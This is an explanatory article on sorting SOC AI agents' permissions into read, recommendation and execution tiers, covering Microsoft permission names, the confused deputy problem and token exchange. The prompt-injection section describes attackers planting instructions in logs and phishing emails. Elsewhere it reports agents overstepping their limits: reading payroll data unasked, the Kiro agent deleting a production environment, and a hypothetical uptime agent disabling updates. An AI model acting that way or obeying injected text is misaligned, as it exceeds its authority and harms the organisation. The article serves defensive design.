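# Permission tiers for AI agents that work on security cases, identity data and response systems

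## What AI agents do in security operations and why their access is risky

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and accounts for signs of attack. Its tools raise alerts, and its analysts work out which ones matter and how to respond. Much of the work is gathering information, such as logs from one tool, account details from another, and whether an internet address appears on lists of known attackers. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads the AI practice at Dariel, says in IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026) that an analyst can spend most of an hour on this before making any judgement. Security teams have begun to hand this work to AI agents, and some now let the agents act on the results.

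An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools to reach a goal. To call a tool, the model writes a request, such as a search of the sign-in log for one account over the past week. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the answer to the text the model is working from. This repeats until the model produces a result. Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, describes the typical "AI analyst" as a language model connected to log, endpoint, ticketing and threat-intelligence platforms, with one or more accounts that have real permissions. Whatever text the model produces, the agent can read or change only what those accounts have permission to read or change.

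The worked numbers below are invented and describe one organisation with 8,000 staff, 9,000 endpoints (laptops, workstations and other machines that run security software) and 12 domain controllers, the servers that check passwords and permissions when people sign in. Its tools raise 400 alerts a day. Its agent runs 15 queries per alert, or 6,000 a day, and proposes 30 response actions a day. The team isolates 60 workstations a quarter, which means cutting them off from the network. A team would want an agent because, at 45 minutes of fetching data per alert, 400 alerts would take 300 hours a day, the full shifts of 37 or 38 people.

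### One case, from alert to containment

A finance employee at this organisation receives an email that seems to come from a supplier, clicks the link, and types her password into a fake sign-in page. Half an hour later, somebody signs in to her account from a country where the organisation has no staff.

The alert appears in the log platform, which collects records of mail, sign-ins and network traffic and compares them with detection rules. The agent first searches the platform for the account's earlier sign-ins, other accounts that the same internet address has tried, colleagues who received the same email, and new inbox rules that hide or forward mail. It then checks the case system for past investigations of the same sender. Each security case records one investigation's alerts, evidence, notes and status.

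The agent next queries the identity directory, which holds the identity data: accounts, roles, groups, devices and login methods. It finds that the employee can approve payments and that someone added a new phone to her account as a login method ten minutes after the odd sign-in. A password reset alone may not remove an intruder who has his own login method. Last, the agent queries the endpoint tool, which records the programs running on each machine, and finds an unfamiliar program on her laptop.

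The agent adds a summary to the case, with a proposed verdict that the account is compromised. It proposes disabling the account, ending its open sessions, removing the added phone and isolating the laptop. An analyst reads the evidence, phones the employee and approves the actions. The directory and the endpoint tool then make the changes. The agent queried these same two systems a minute earlier, so "access to the identity directory" is too coarse a description of what an agent may do, because looking up a login method and deleting one call for different permissions in the same product.

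Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent does part of this job. It starts when a supported alert appears, examines the evidence and classifies the alert. The agent resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves incidents open for an analyst when it judges the attack to be real. For phishing reports, Microsoft lists five permissions. Four let the agent read data, including the content of emails, and the fifth lets it manage alerts. Support for identity alerts is still in preview and covers three types. One is an account compromised after a password spray, an attack that tries a few common passwords on many accounts.

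### Three tiers of access

The read tier lets an agent look up and combine data for a case, which analysts call enrichment, without changing any system. All 15 queries in the finance case belong here. Read access can still expose a great deal of data. Patel describes a large financial services firm whose agent, during a phishing investigation, queried human resources and payroll data without approval to "gather full employee context". Patel does not name the firm, so the story is an anecdote, but the causes he gives, a vague prompt and an account with too much access, are ordinary. At 6,000 queries a day, no one will inspect each query before it runs, so the permissions have to limit what the agent can read.

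The recommendation tier lets an agent record a proposed verdict or action that has no effect until someone else acts on it. The summary and the four proposed actions in the finance case are recommendations. A person can read 30 of these a day. Microsoft's agent goes beyond this tier when it resolves a false alarm, because the alert closes without anyone else acting. A recommendation can still do harm if the reader accepts it too easily, and Patel warns that analysts may stop questioning a tool that sounds authoritative.

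The execution tier lets an agent put changes into effect, with or without a person approving each one. It covers disabling the account and isolating the laptop. Security software took such actions before language models. Slankamenac notes in IT-Online that firewalls block traffic automatically and that orchestration tools have run predefined playbooks for years, and Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes a Microsoft Defender function that isolates endpoints and disables compromised accounts during an attack. With an agent, a model chooses among the possible actions. Vendors already sell such agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) covers a product that, by the vendor's account, contains high-confidence identity threats on its own.

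The tiers describe an agent's authority, not its autonomy. Zeltser's *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* defines authority as what the AI may do and autonomy as how independently it may do it. An agent that can isolate laptops only after an analyst approves has execution authority but little autonomy. Autonomy has its own scales, and *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes setting it separately for each kind of action.

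An agent identity is an account that belongs to one agent, with its own permissions, owner and log trail. With delegated access, an agent acts on behalf of a user and draws on that user's permissions. Microsoft recommends creating a new identity for the triage agent, but customers can instead connect an existing user account, whose access the agent inherits. An account with broad permissions would give the agent broad access, so Microsoft advises customers who connect one to use a dedicated account with minimal permissions. With either kind of access, a program commonly presents a token, a digital pass, along with its request. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions that state which operations it allows. If the finance case's agent holds a token whose only scope is reading sign-in records, it cannot use that token to disable an account, whatever the model writes.

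### Why security tools are a special case

An AI agent in a security team works with more sensitive records than one that books meetings or answers customers. Case files contain private email and notes about staff under suspicion. Identity data would give an attacker a map of the organisation. Even with only the agent's read tier, an intruder could learn which accounts have administrator rights, which lack a second login factor, and which of the intruder's actions the defenders have noticed.

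The response systems can also shut the organisation down. On 11 March 2026 attackers wiped thousands of devices at Stryker, a US medical technology company, by abusing its Microsoft Intune environment, a legitimate tool for managing devices. Cybersecurity Dive reported the abuse of Intune and said Stryker had told regulators that the attack had a material impact on its first-quarter earnings. According to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026), the attack disrupted order processing, manufacturing and shipping, and the delays meant that some cases needing personalised implants had to be rescheduled. The attackers also used a malicious file, which Stryker disclosed on 23 March after first reporting no malware, but the file served to hide their activity and could not spread.

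No AI agent took part in that attack, but an agent with broad execution rights would hold the same kind of power, and the same remedy applies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) urged organisations to give administrative roles minimal permissions and to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions such as wiping a device. The invented organisation needs 60 workstation isolations a quarter, but a permission to isolate any endpoint covers 9,000 machines, 150 times as many. If the permission also covers servers, 12 tool calls could cut off every domain controller and lock most of the staff out of whatever depends on them. Security teams call this reach the blast radius, meaning everything an agent could expose or change if it went wrong, given its permissions and limits.

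Attackers also write part of what a security agent reads. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, and the model may follow them as if they came from its operator. Anyone can plant such text on a web page and hope that an agent finds it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) explain in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that attackers have a more reliable way to reach a security team's agent, because they choose the text of many web addresses, domain lookups and attempted usernames that end up in the logs. They don't need a password or access to the internal network, since even a failed sign-in can record the username they entered. The phishing email in the finance case is a longer example of text that a criminal wrote and the agent has to read. The design of the read tier has to address how such text travels through a case and what blocks it.

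### The confused deputy

The underlying weakness is called the confused deputy problem, in which someone with fewer rights gets a privileged program to misuse its privileges. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term in an account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

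The code that wrote the output was correct at first. In Hardy's analysis, it became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but every new sensitive file would need another check. He preferred what he called a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer can hand over a capability only for a file he may write to himself, so he cannot direct the compiler to write to the billing records.

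Like Hardy's compiler, a security agent can use its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. This can happen in two ways. Suppose a junior analyst isn't allowed to open payroll records, but the agent's account is. If she asks the agent for them, the payroll system accepts the request because it comes from a permitted account. Or suppose a phishing email says that the sender is an approved supplier and that the case should be closed. The sender has no rights in the case system, but the agent may be able to close the case. This second problem is harder to deal with than Hardy's because a language model receives evidence and instructions as the same plain text. Like the compiler's list of forbidden file names, a warning in the prompt to ignore suspicious requests may stop some attempts but leaves the permission in place.

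### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released joint guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of these five countries.

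The agencies sort the dangers into five categories:

- **Privilege risks** arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from faulty set-up, such as a system that checks permissions once at start-up and relies on the old answer afterwards.
- **Behaviour risks** cover agents that pursue a goal by unintended means. The agencies' example is an agent with the task of maximising uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts.
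- **Structural risks** come from the links between agents, tools and outside data, along which one error or compromise can spread.
- **Accountability risks** concern the difficulty of tracing which component caused an action when the decision passed through several agents and the logs are scattered.

Their example of a confused deputy is a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and, through carefully worded requests, uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs show what looks like normal activity by a trusted agent, which delays detection. Such misleading logs would do more harm in a security team than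 in procurement, because the analysts who should notice the intrusion rely on them.

The agencies recommend giving agents separate roles with clear boundaries, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", which roughly match the division between reading and executing. They also advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would block the first query in the finance case, because sign-in histories and private email are sensitive even if the agent can only read them. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took a less restrictive position, calling agentic AI a potential "force multiplier for cyber defenders" and advising organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's privileges. Many organisations have already gone further. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% let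 agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action their agents take.

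## Sorting every action into a tier

The team has to sort operations rather than products, because one product can both look things up and change them, as the endpoint tool did in the finance case. An operation is a single action that a credential allows, such as reading a device's record or isolating the device.

The list of operations should come from the permissions on the agent's accounts. The tool descriptions in its prompt are a poor substitute, because a tool named "check device" may run on a credential that can also isolate the device, and anyone who steals the credential can use all of it. For each operation, the team asks five questions:

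1. What does it change? A log search changes nothing, while disabling an account stops someone working.
2. Can the agent undo the change with the authority it already has?
3. How many people or machines can it affect? The count should cover everything the permission reaches, even if the agent normally touches one laptop at a time.
4. What data does it reveal, and to whom?
5. Does it touch permissions or logs?

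An operation that changes nothing and shows data only to the security team belongs in the read tier, and one that only records a proposal belongs in the recommendation tier. Everything else is execution, and the team should require more approval when an operation affects more people or a mistake would be harder to undo. People should normally make any changes to permissions or logs themselves. An agent that can change its own permissions can leave the tier the team chose for it, and if it can alter logs, nobody can check afterwards what it did.

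An action's reversibility and the harm it does need to be judged separately. In the finance case, the agent could reverse two of the four actions it proposed by itself, by re-enabling the account and reconnecting the laptop. It could not restore the ended sessions, and only the phone's owner could register the removed phone again. Yet an innocent user whose session is ended only has to sign in once more, while one whose account is disabled loses the afternoon, even though the agent can re-enable the account.

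### Action classes and the undo test

Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix gives a team somewhere to record the answers. It is a table with one row per security workflow, such as isolating endpoints after a detection, and each row sets the agent's autonomy separately for five classes of action:

- Read covers queries of logs, tickets and mailboxes.
- Write covers changes that the agent can reverse.
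- Send covers messages to anyone outside the team that runs the agent.
- Spend covers commitments of money, credits or cloud quota.
- Delete covers whatever comes back only from a saved copy or by building it again.

Each row also lists the person accountable for the agent, the point at which someone approves or reverses its actions, the harm that remains possible, and the events and expiry date that reopen the decision.

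The undo test separates Write from Delete. The team lists every change an action makes in the target system and asks whether the agent could reverse each one there with the authority it already holds. If there is any change it couldn't reverse, the action is a Delete. A backup or a quarantine folder doesn't alter the result, because somebody had to save that copy beforehand. Zeltser excludes such safeguards because any team could otherwise relabel a dangerous action by adding a recovery step, and the label would be wrong if that step failed.

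Isolation passes the test because in Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's endpoint tool, the Machine.Isolate permission lets a program both cut a device off and reconnect it. However, Microsoft warns that a device behind a full VPN tunnel, which sends all its traffic through the company network, can't reach Defender's cloud service after isolation. A release command presumably wouldn't arrive either, so the agent may be unable to undo its isolation of a home worker's laptop. Microsoft also accepts at most 1,500 release calls an hour, so if the agent wrongly isolated all 9,000 of the invented organisation's endpoints, releasing them would take more than five hours.

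### Levels of autonomy

The class of an action does not determine how independently the agent may perform it, so the matrix adds five levels of independence. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposed a very similar scale. Both scales adapt the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, and for any action that changes something, both map onto the three tiers of access.

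| Level | Security Autonomy Matrix | Mohsin and colleagues | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person does all the work | Analysts handle every alert and response by hand | None |
| 1 | The AI drafts and a person acts | The AI scores alerts and recommends actions | Recommendation |
| 2 | The AI acts after a person approves each action | The AI prepares a response and waits for approval of critical actions | Execution |
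| 3 | The AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions | The AI carries out defined tasks and analysts supervise | Execution |
| 4 | The AI acts and a person audits afterwards | The AI runs whole functions and analysts set policy and audit | Execution |

The execution tier spans three levels, so a team that assigns an operation to it must still choose a level. Zeltser regards the step from Level 2 to Level 3 as the biggest jump in authority, because Level 3 is the first at which the agent acts without a person approving each action. He also recommends Level 2 or lower for costly or irreversible actions whenever the agent reads untrusted content, which security agents routinely do when they read attackers' emails.

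Mohsin and colleagues try to calculate the right level of autonomy with the formula A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T), where C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the AI, all between 0 and 1, and the two λ values are weights. Trust depends on the system's explainability, past performance and uncertainty. For example, isolating a domain controller is simple (C = 0.2) but carries the maximum risk (R = 1). With both weights at 0.5 and trust at 0.9, the formula gives A = 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.94, which is in the range for Level 4. Trust would have to drop to about 0.33 before the result fell to Level 2.

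That is a serious flaw, because full trust yields full autonomy no matter how high the risk, and an agent can build a good record on laptops without anyone learning how it handles a domain controller. The equation also leaves out whether the agent can undo the action. The paper's examples restrict the agent more than the equation does. At Level 2, the response tool still waits for an analyst before it isolates critical servers or privileged accounts. A team should follow the examples and use the equation as a reminder of what to consider.

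The idea of setting autonomy piece by piece is older than either scale. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* that each of a system's four functions could have its own degree of automation, so designers should not choose a single level for the whole system. The functions were gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. They said designers should first consider the effects on the people involved, such as complacency and lost skill, and then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong outcome. Gathering and analysing information correspond roughly to the read tier, choosing a decision to the recommendation tier, and carrying it out to the execution tier.

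All three schemes leave some distinctions for the team to make. The 2000 model treats carrying out a decision as one function, whether the decision concerns a laptop or a domain controller. Mohsin and colleagues put removing phishing emails, blocking internet addresses and isolating endpoints together at Level 3, although an agent can reconnect an endpoint but may not be able to restore an email. Zeltser's classes reflect that difference, but every query is a Read, so a search of one ticket queue is in the same class as a search of every mailbox. When using his matrix, the team has to judge the size of the possible damage for each workflow.

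### Hard cases

Closing a case belongs in the execution tier, even though the undo test makes it a Write because anyone can reopen the case. Closing removes the case from the queue that people look at, and an undo is useless if nobody knows that it is needed. If the agent closed 300 of the organisation's 400 daily alerts as false alarms and was wrong about 1% of them, it would hide three real attacks a day. Mohsin and colleagues allow automatic dismissal at Levels 2 and 3, with analysts still reviewing what the AI dismissed. Without that review, automatic dismissal would be hard to defend. Suppressing an alert also belongs in the execution tier, and doing it through a rule is worse because the rule hides future alerts too. Broad suppression rules should stay with people because they are in effect changes to the logs.

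Killing a process is a Delete, even though the system may restart the program, because it erases the program's memory, which with some malware holds the only copy of the evidence. Zeltser's approach lets a team give the same action different levels in different workflows. For example, an agent could restart stuck web servers on its own but need approval to kill a program that an intruder may have planted.

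Quarantining a file counts as a Delete because the agent can't reverse it with the permission it used. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a file* describes an action that stops the running process, quarantines the file and deletes related data such as registry keys, which store Windows settings. An analyst can apply it to as many as 1,000 devices. To restore the file, an administrator has to run a command on each device, which would take 83 hours for 1,000 devices at five minutes each. According to Microsoft, the command restores every custom-blocked file quarantined on the device in the past 30 days, so undoing one mistake could bring back real malware. A team could give the agent a remote shell so that it could run the restore command itself, but that permission is far more dangerous than the permission to quarantine files.

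A password reset also fails the undo test, since the agent can set another password but can't restore the old one, which it never knew. That is a nuisance for an ordinary user, but the larger problem is that whoever sets a password can sign in with it, at least where the account has no second login factor. The permission *User-PasswordProfile.ReadWrite.All* lets an app reset passwords for all users, which gives it a way into many of their accounts. Disabling an account is the safer first step in containment. *User.EnableDisableAccount.All* lets an agent both disable and enable accounts, so it can undo the action, but a misled agent could also re-enable an account that the team had disabled to keep an intruder out.

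The undo test is most misleading for roles. An agent that adds someone to an administrator role can also remove them, so granting a role counts as a Write, like editing a ticket. But removing the person doesn't undo what they did while they had the role, which may include creating a second account for themselves. Zeltser accepts the classification and has the team record the danger as residual risk. Letting the question about permissions override the undo test is simpler here. Microsoft warns that the AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All permission in Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach its cloud services, lets an app grant itself further privileges. It gives a similar warning about Application.ReadWrite.All, which lets an app manage other apps' credentials and act as them. An agent with either permission can expand its own access, so it has no fixed tier.

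A remote shell lets its user run commands on another machine, so it can fall into any tier. Microsoft's *Investigate entities on devices using live response* divides the commands of Defender's shell by role. Analysts with basic rights can list processes, view registry values and download files. Those with advanced rights can also run scripts, put files on the device and delete things. This division is sensible for human analysts, and basic rights come close to the read tier. Cancelling a command stops it in the portal, but a deletion may continue on the device. For an agent that can run code, Zeltser's rule is to classify the code by its effects and, if nobody can predict them, to have a person inspect and approve each run.

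Submitting a suspicious file or link to an outside analysis service is a Send, though an agent's designers may well list it with the read tools because it feels like a lookup. Some services share the files they receive with their other customers, so an agent that mistakes a genuine contract for a malicious file may disclose it by uploading it. Attackers can also watch these services for their own malware and learn that someone has found it. If the service opens a link that was unique to one employee, the attacker learns that the employee's address works. If the link approves a payment or resets a password, opening it may complete the action. Searching by hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, reveals much less and can usually stay in the read tier. Uploading belongs in the execution tier, and the team should check whether one key to the service allows both.

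### Why the target matters

These classifications assume an ordinary target. Microsoft's tiered administration model for Windows networks ranks accounts and machines by how much control they would give an attacker. Tier 0 contains the domain controllers, the directory's administrators, and every system that can control either. Tier 1 contains other servers and business applications, and Tier 2 contains workstations and other user devices. An account must not control anything in a more privileged tier. Tier 0 administrators must also avoid signing in to workstations, where an intruder could steal their credentials. Microsoft later absorbed the model into a broader one that includes cloud services, but the numbers remain convenient for ranking targets. They are separate from the three tiers of access, which rank what the agent does.

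The risk of opening a remote shell depends heavily on the target machine. Live response scripts run with the machine's highest privileges, so on a workstation they give control of that machine and any credentials on it. A domain controller, however, stores the directory's database, which includes a hash of every account's password. A script can copy those hashes, and an attacker who has them can impersonate any user, including the administrators. A shell on one of the invented organisation's 12 domain controllers therefore amounts to control of the directory and all 8,000 staff accounts. Even collecting a file, which is a Read, becomes a Tier 0 operation if the file is a backup of that database.

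The response system also belongs in Tier 0. If Defender can run scripts on domain controllers, anyone who controls Defender controls the directory. An agent that can open a shell on every machine therefore has a Tier 0account, and routinely reading phishing emails with that account is the kind of mixing that Microsoft's model exists to prevent. Microsoft provides a separate switch for live response on servers but recommends turning it on, and the switch applies to print servers and domain controllers alike.

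An agent with permission to change passwords so it can help locked-out staff may also be able to take over administrators' accounts. Office 365 for IT Pros (2025), a guide for Microsoft administrators, describes changing the password of an account that held administrator roles. A person using an app would normally need an extra role to do this, but when the app acted under its own identity, its permission to write passwords was enough. An organisation should try the change on a test administrator account before relying on any limit on whose passwords the agent can change.

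The invented organisation should therefore write "isolate a workstation" and "isolate a domain controller" as separate entries, even though the product has one permission for both. Zeltser's sample row for isolation similarly requires the incident response lead's approval to isolate any server or more than five workstations. Defender can restrict a user to particular groups of devices, but Microsoft describes that restriction for tokens obtained with a user's credentials, so a team shouldn't assume that it applies to an agent with its own application permission. Where the product can't apply different permissions to different targets, something outside the model has to check the target before the call goes through.

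### Operations and their permission names

The table applies the five questions to 17 operations in Microsoft Graph and Defender for Endpoint. "People only" marks operations that the organisation should never let the agent execute. An asterisk marks a permission that covers operations from different tiers.

| Operation | Class | Tier | Main reason | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search sign-in and audit logs | Read | Read | Changes nothing, but exposes staff activity | AuditLog.Read.All (Graph) |
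| Read a case | Read | Read | Changes nothing, but may reveal private evidence | SecurityIncident.Read.All (Graph) |
| List devices | Read | Read | Changes nothing, but maps the network | Machine.Read.All* (Defender) |
| Collect a file from a workstation | Read | Read | Leaves the file in place, but may expose private documents | Machine.LiveResponse* (Defender) |
| Comment on an alert | Write | Recommendation | Has no effect until an analyst acts | SecurityAlert.ReadWrite.All* (Graph) |
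| Add a proposed verdict to a case summary | Write | Recommendation | Has no effect unless other software acts on it | SecurityIncident.ReadWrite.All* (Graph) |
| Close a case | Write | Execution | People stop looking at it | SecurityIncident.ReadWrite.All* (Graph) |
| Isolate or release a workstation | Write | Execution | Affects one user, and the agent can usually reverse it | Machine.Isolate (Defender) |
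| Isolate a domain controller | Write | Execution, people only | Can stop sign-ins across the organisation | Machine.Isolate (Defender) |
| Stop and quarantine a file | Delete | Execution | Destroys process memory and needs manual restoration | Machine.StopAndQuarantine (Defender) |
| Block or allow a file everywhere | Write | Execution | Reaches many devices at once | Ti.ReadWrite* (Defender) |
| Disable or enable an account | Write | Execution | Stops one person working, or lets an intruder back in | User.EnableDisableAccount.All (Graph) |
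| Reset a user's password | Delete | Execution | The old password is lost, and the agent knows the new one | User-PasswordProfile.ReadWrite.All (Graph) |
| Run a script on a workstation | Any | Execution | The effects depend on the script | Machine.LiveResponse* (Defender) |
| Upload a script to the shared library | Write | Execution, people only | Widens what the remote shell can do | Library.Manage* (Defender) |
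| Add a member to an administrator role | Write | Execution, people only | Changes permissions, possibly the agent's own | RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory (Graph) |
| Remove a device from Defender | Delete | Execution, people only | Stops the flow of security records | Machine.Offboard (Defender) |

Most teams will first encounter bundled permissions when an agent works on cases, which Microsoft calls incidents. An agent with `SecurityIncident.Read.All` can read incidents but can't write its conclusions into them. To add a summary or a tag, it needs `SecurityIncident.ReadWrite.All`, which also lets it change the severity, reassign the case or mark it resolved. Microsoft lists no narrower permission for the update. According to Microsoft's documentation, its older interface also changes status and comments through one call. Alerts have a similar problem. Tracecat's *Microsoft Graph Security*,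 the documentation of an automation product, lists `SecurityAlert.ReadWrite.All` as the least permission an app needs to add a comment, and that permission lets the app write to all security alerts. An agent meant only to recommend therefore has execution authority if it can write its recommendations into the case or alert. To avoid this, the team can have the agent write elsewhere or go through a service that accepts only summaries and comments.

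The remote shell has the same defect in a more dangerous form. Defender's portal separates basic from advanced commands for people, but the programming interface does not. Microsoft's *Run live response commands on a device* lists one permission, Machine.LiveResponse, for collecting a file, placing a file and running a script. Restricting uploads is a partial remedy, because a script has to be in Defender's library before anyone can run it. Akto, a vendor whose product uses the programming interface, lists a separate permission for uploading, Library.Manage. An agent without that permission can run only scripts that other people have uploaded. It can still choose the arguments, however, so a general-purpose script that executes any text it receives would undo the restriction.

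Machine.Read.All has the display name "Read all machine profiles", but Microsoft's *Stop and quarantine file API* lists it among the permissions that are each enough to stop a program and delete its file. If that is accurate, an agent in the read tier can delete files on every supported device, subject to Microsoft's limits on which files qualify. The listing may be a mistake. D3 Security's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* gives the same list, but D3 connects to Defender and could easily have copied it from Microsoft. A team can check in a few minutes by sending the request with a read-only token, against a harmless file on a test machine. Until then, it should not count Machine.Read.All as a read permission.

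Permission names also go out of date. Microsoft keeps adding narrower permissions, and next year it may split up a bundle that forces a compromise today. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) recommends making someone responsible for watching for new permissions. On a security team, that person should also maintain the table and move the agent to the narrower permission when one appears.

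## Giving each tier its own identity and credentials

Sorting the operations into tiers has no effect until the agent's accounts are set up to match the table. For each tier, the team has to decide whose account the agent uses, what that account may do and how long its credentials last.

### Three ways to give an agent access

An agent can use an analyst's account, act on a user's behalf with a delegated token, or work under its own identity. The choice matters most when something goes wrong, such as when the agent follows an instruction that the criminal hid in the phishing email from the finance case.

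| | Borrowed account | Delegated token | Own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose permissions apply | The analyst's, in full | The user's, cut down to the token's scopes | The agent's |
| What the log shows | The analyst did everything | The user and the agent, if the token carries both names and the product logs them | The agent, but not who asked |
| What a hijacked run can reach | Everything the analyst can reach, until someone changes the login | What the token allows, until it expires | Everything the agent's account can reach, whoever is asking |

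Letting an agent use an analyst's account takes the least work, because the account already has every permission the job could need, but those permissions also increase the damage a hijacked agent could do. A senior analyst at the invented organisation may be able to read all 8,000 mailboxes and isolate any of the 9,000 endpoints, so a hijacked agent using her account could do both. Everything it did would be logged under her name, and investigators would first have to work out which actions were really hers. Disabling the account to stop the agent would also lock her out in the middle of an incident.

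A delegated token avoids most of this, but it needs a user. Many of the 400 daily alerts arrive when nobody has asked the agent for anything, so the agent needs its own identity to handle them. Delegation suits questions from an analyst, who should get only what she could have looked up herself.

An agent with its own identity can have a narrow set of rights, and the team can switch it off without affecting anyone else. However, its log entries may not show why it acted. Michael Scott, the security chief of Immuta, which sells data-access controls, points out in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that a log entry for a service account doesn't identify who authorised the access. Microsoft recommends logging the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, the resource, the action, the time and the user it acted for, if any.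 It also recommends adding an identifier to link each entry to the rest of the run. Without the user's name, the team could see that the agent had opened the finance employee's mailbox, but not whether an alert or a curious colleague had prompted it.

### The Kiro incident at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, change a system that shows customers what they spend, and the system then failed. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers also made the changes without the approval normally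 required from a second person.

Amazon rejected this account in a public statement and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief, affected only AWS Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Neither account explains whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned those requests off.

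Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about an earlier outage, which employees linked to another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that this outage was also user error and didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. In its public statement, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Fortune (2026) later described internal Amazon documents that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" before someone deleted the reference. Amazon said publicly that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause.

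Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have deleted the environment. That is a good reason to give an agent a role with fewer permissions than the engineer's. Whichever account is correct, Kiro could not have deleted the environment with a role that lacked permission to delete it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which adds a second person but doesn't by itself reduce the permissions an agent inherits.

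### The overlap rule

When an agent acts for a user, it should be able to do only what the user and the agent are each permitted to do. In set notation, E = U ∩ A, where U is the set of operations the user may perform, A is the set the agent may perform, and E is the set the agent may perform for that user. Each operation must specify a target as well as an action, so that reading one mailbox and reading every mailbox count as different operations.

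In the finance case, the rule might give these results for a senior and a junior analyst who use the same read agent:

| Operation | Senior analyst | Junior analyst | Read agent | Agent working for the senior | Agent working for the junior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search sign-in logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read any mailbox | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Isolate a workstation | Yes | No | No | No | No |

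Suppose the systems check only the user's rights. The senior analyst asks the agent to summarise the phishing email, which contains a hidden instruction to isolate the laptops of everyone who approves payments. The endpoint tool carries out the agent's request because the analyst is allowed to isolate workstations. Under the overlap rule, the request would fail because the agent itself doesn't have that right.

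If the systems check only the agent's rights, the agent becomes a confused deputy. The junior analyst can use it to read the finance employee's email, which he has no right to read himself. The overlap rule would block the request because he lacks that right.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give a more destructive example in their joint guidance. An organisation gives an agent that installs software updates broad write access to its devices' files. An insider asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. Checking the insider's permissions as well would have prevented the deletion. In an interview with Help Net Security, Scott argues for the other half of the rule, that an agent shouldn't automatically receive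 all of an employee's access, because it may complete a task in ways nobody anticipated when granting the permissions.

The rule doesn't protect anything that both the agent and the user can access. A hidden instruction could still make the agent read any mailbox while it works for the senior analyst, so the team also has to limit access to what the case requires. When an alert starts the agent automatically, there are no user rights to check, so the agent's own rights are the only limit.

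Data can also leak through the agent's results. If the agent copies a private email into the case for the senior analyst, the junior analyst may be able to read it there. To prevent this, Microsoft requires anyone who views its triage agent's results to have at least the same permissions as the agent. But each time the team widens the agent's access, it must also widen its analysts' access or stop some of them from seeing the results.

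### Token exchange step by step

A login service can apply the overlap rule when it issues the agent's token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to do this as an extension of OAuth 2.0, a standard that many services use for tokens. A program submits a token it already has and receives another for use with a different service. Suppose the junior analyst asks the agent whether anything unusual has run on the finance employee's laptop:

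1. The analyst signs in, and the organisation's login service issues a token in his name. A field called `may_act` identifies the read agent as a program that may act for him.
2. The agent sends the login service his token, called the subject token, and its own, called the actor token. It asks for a token that works with the endpoint tool and allows it to read device records. It also authenticates itself, so a thief who has only the analyst's token can't make the exchange.
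3. The login service validates both tokens and checks that `may_act` identifies this agent. It then applies the organisation's policy, which should allow no more than the overlap.
4. The login service issues a new token, and the agent presents it to the endpoint tool.
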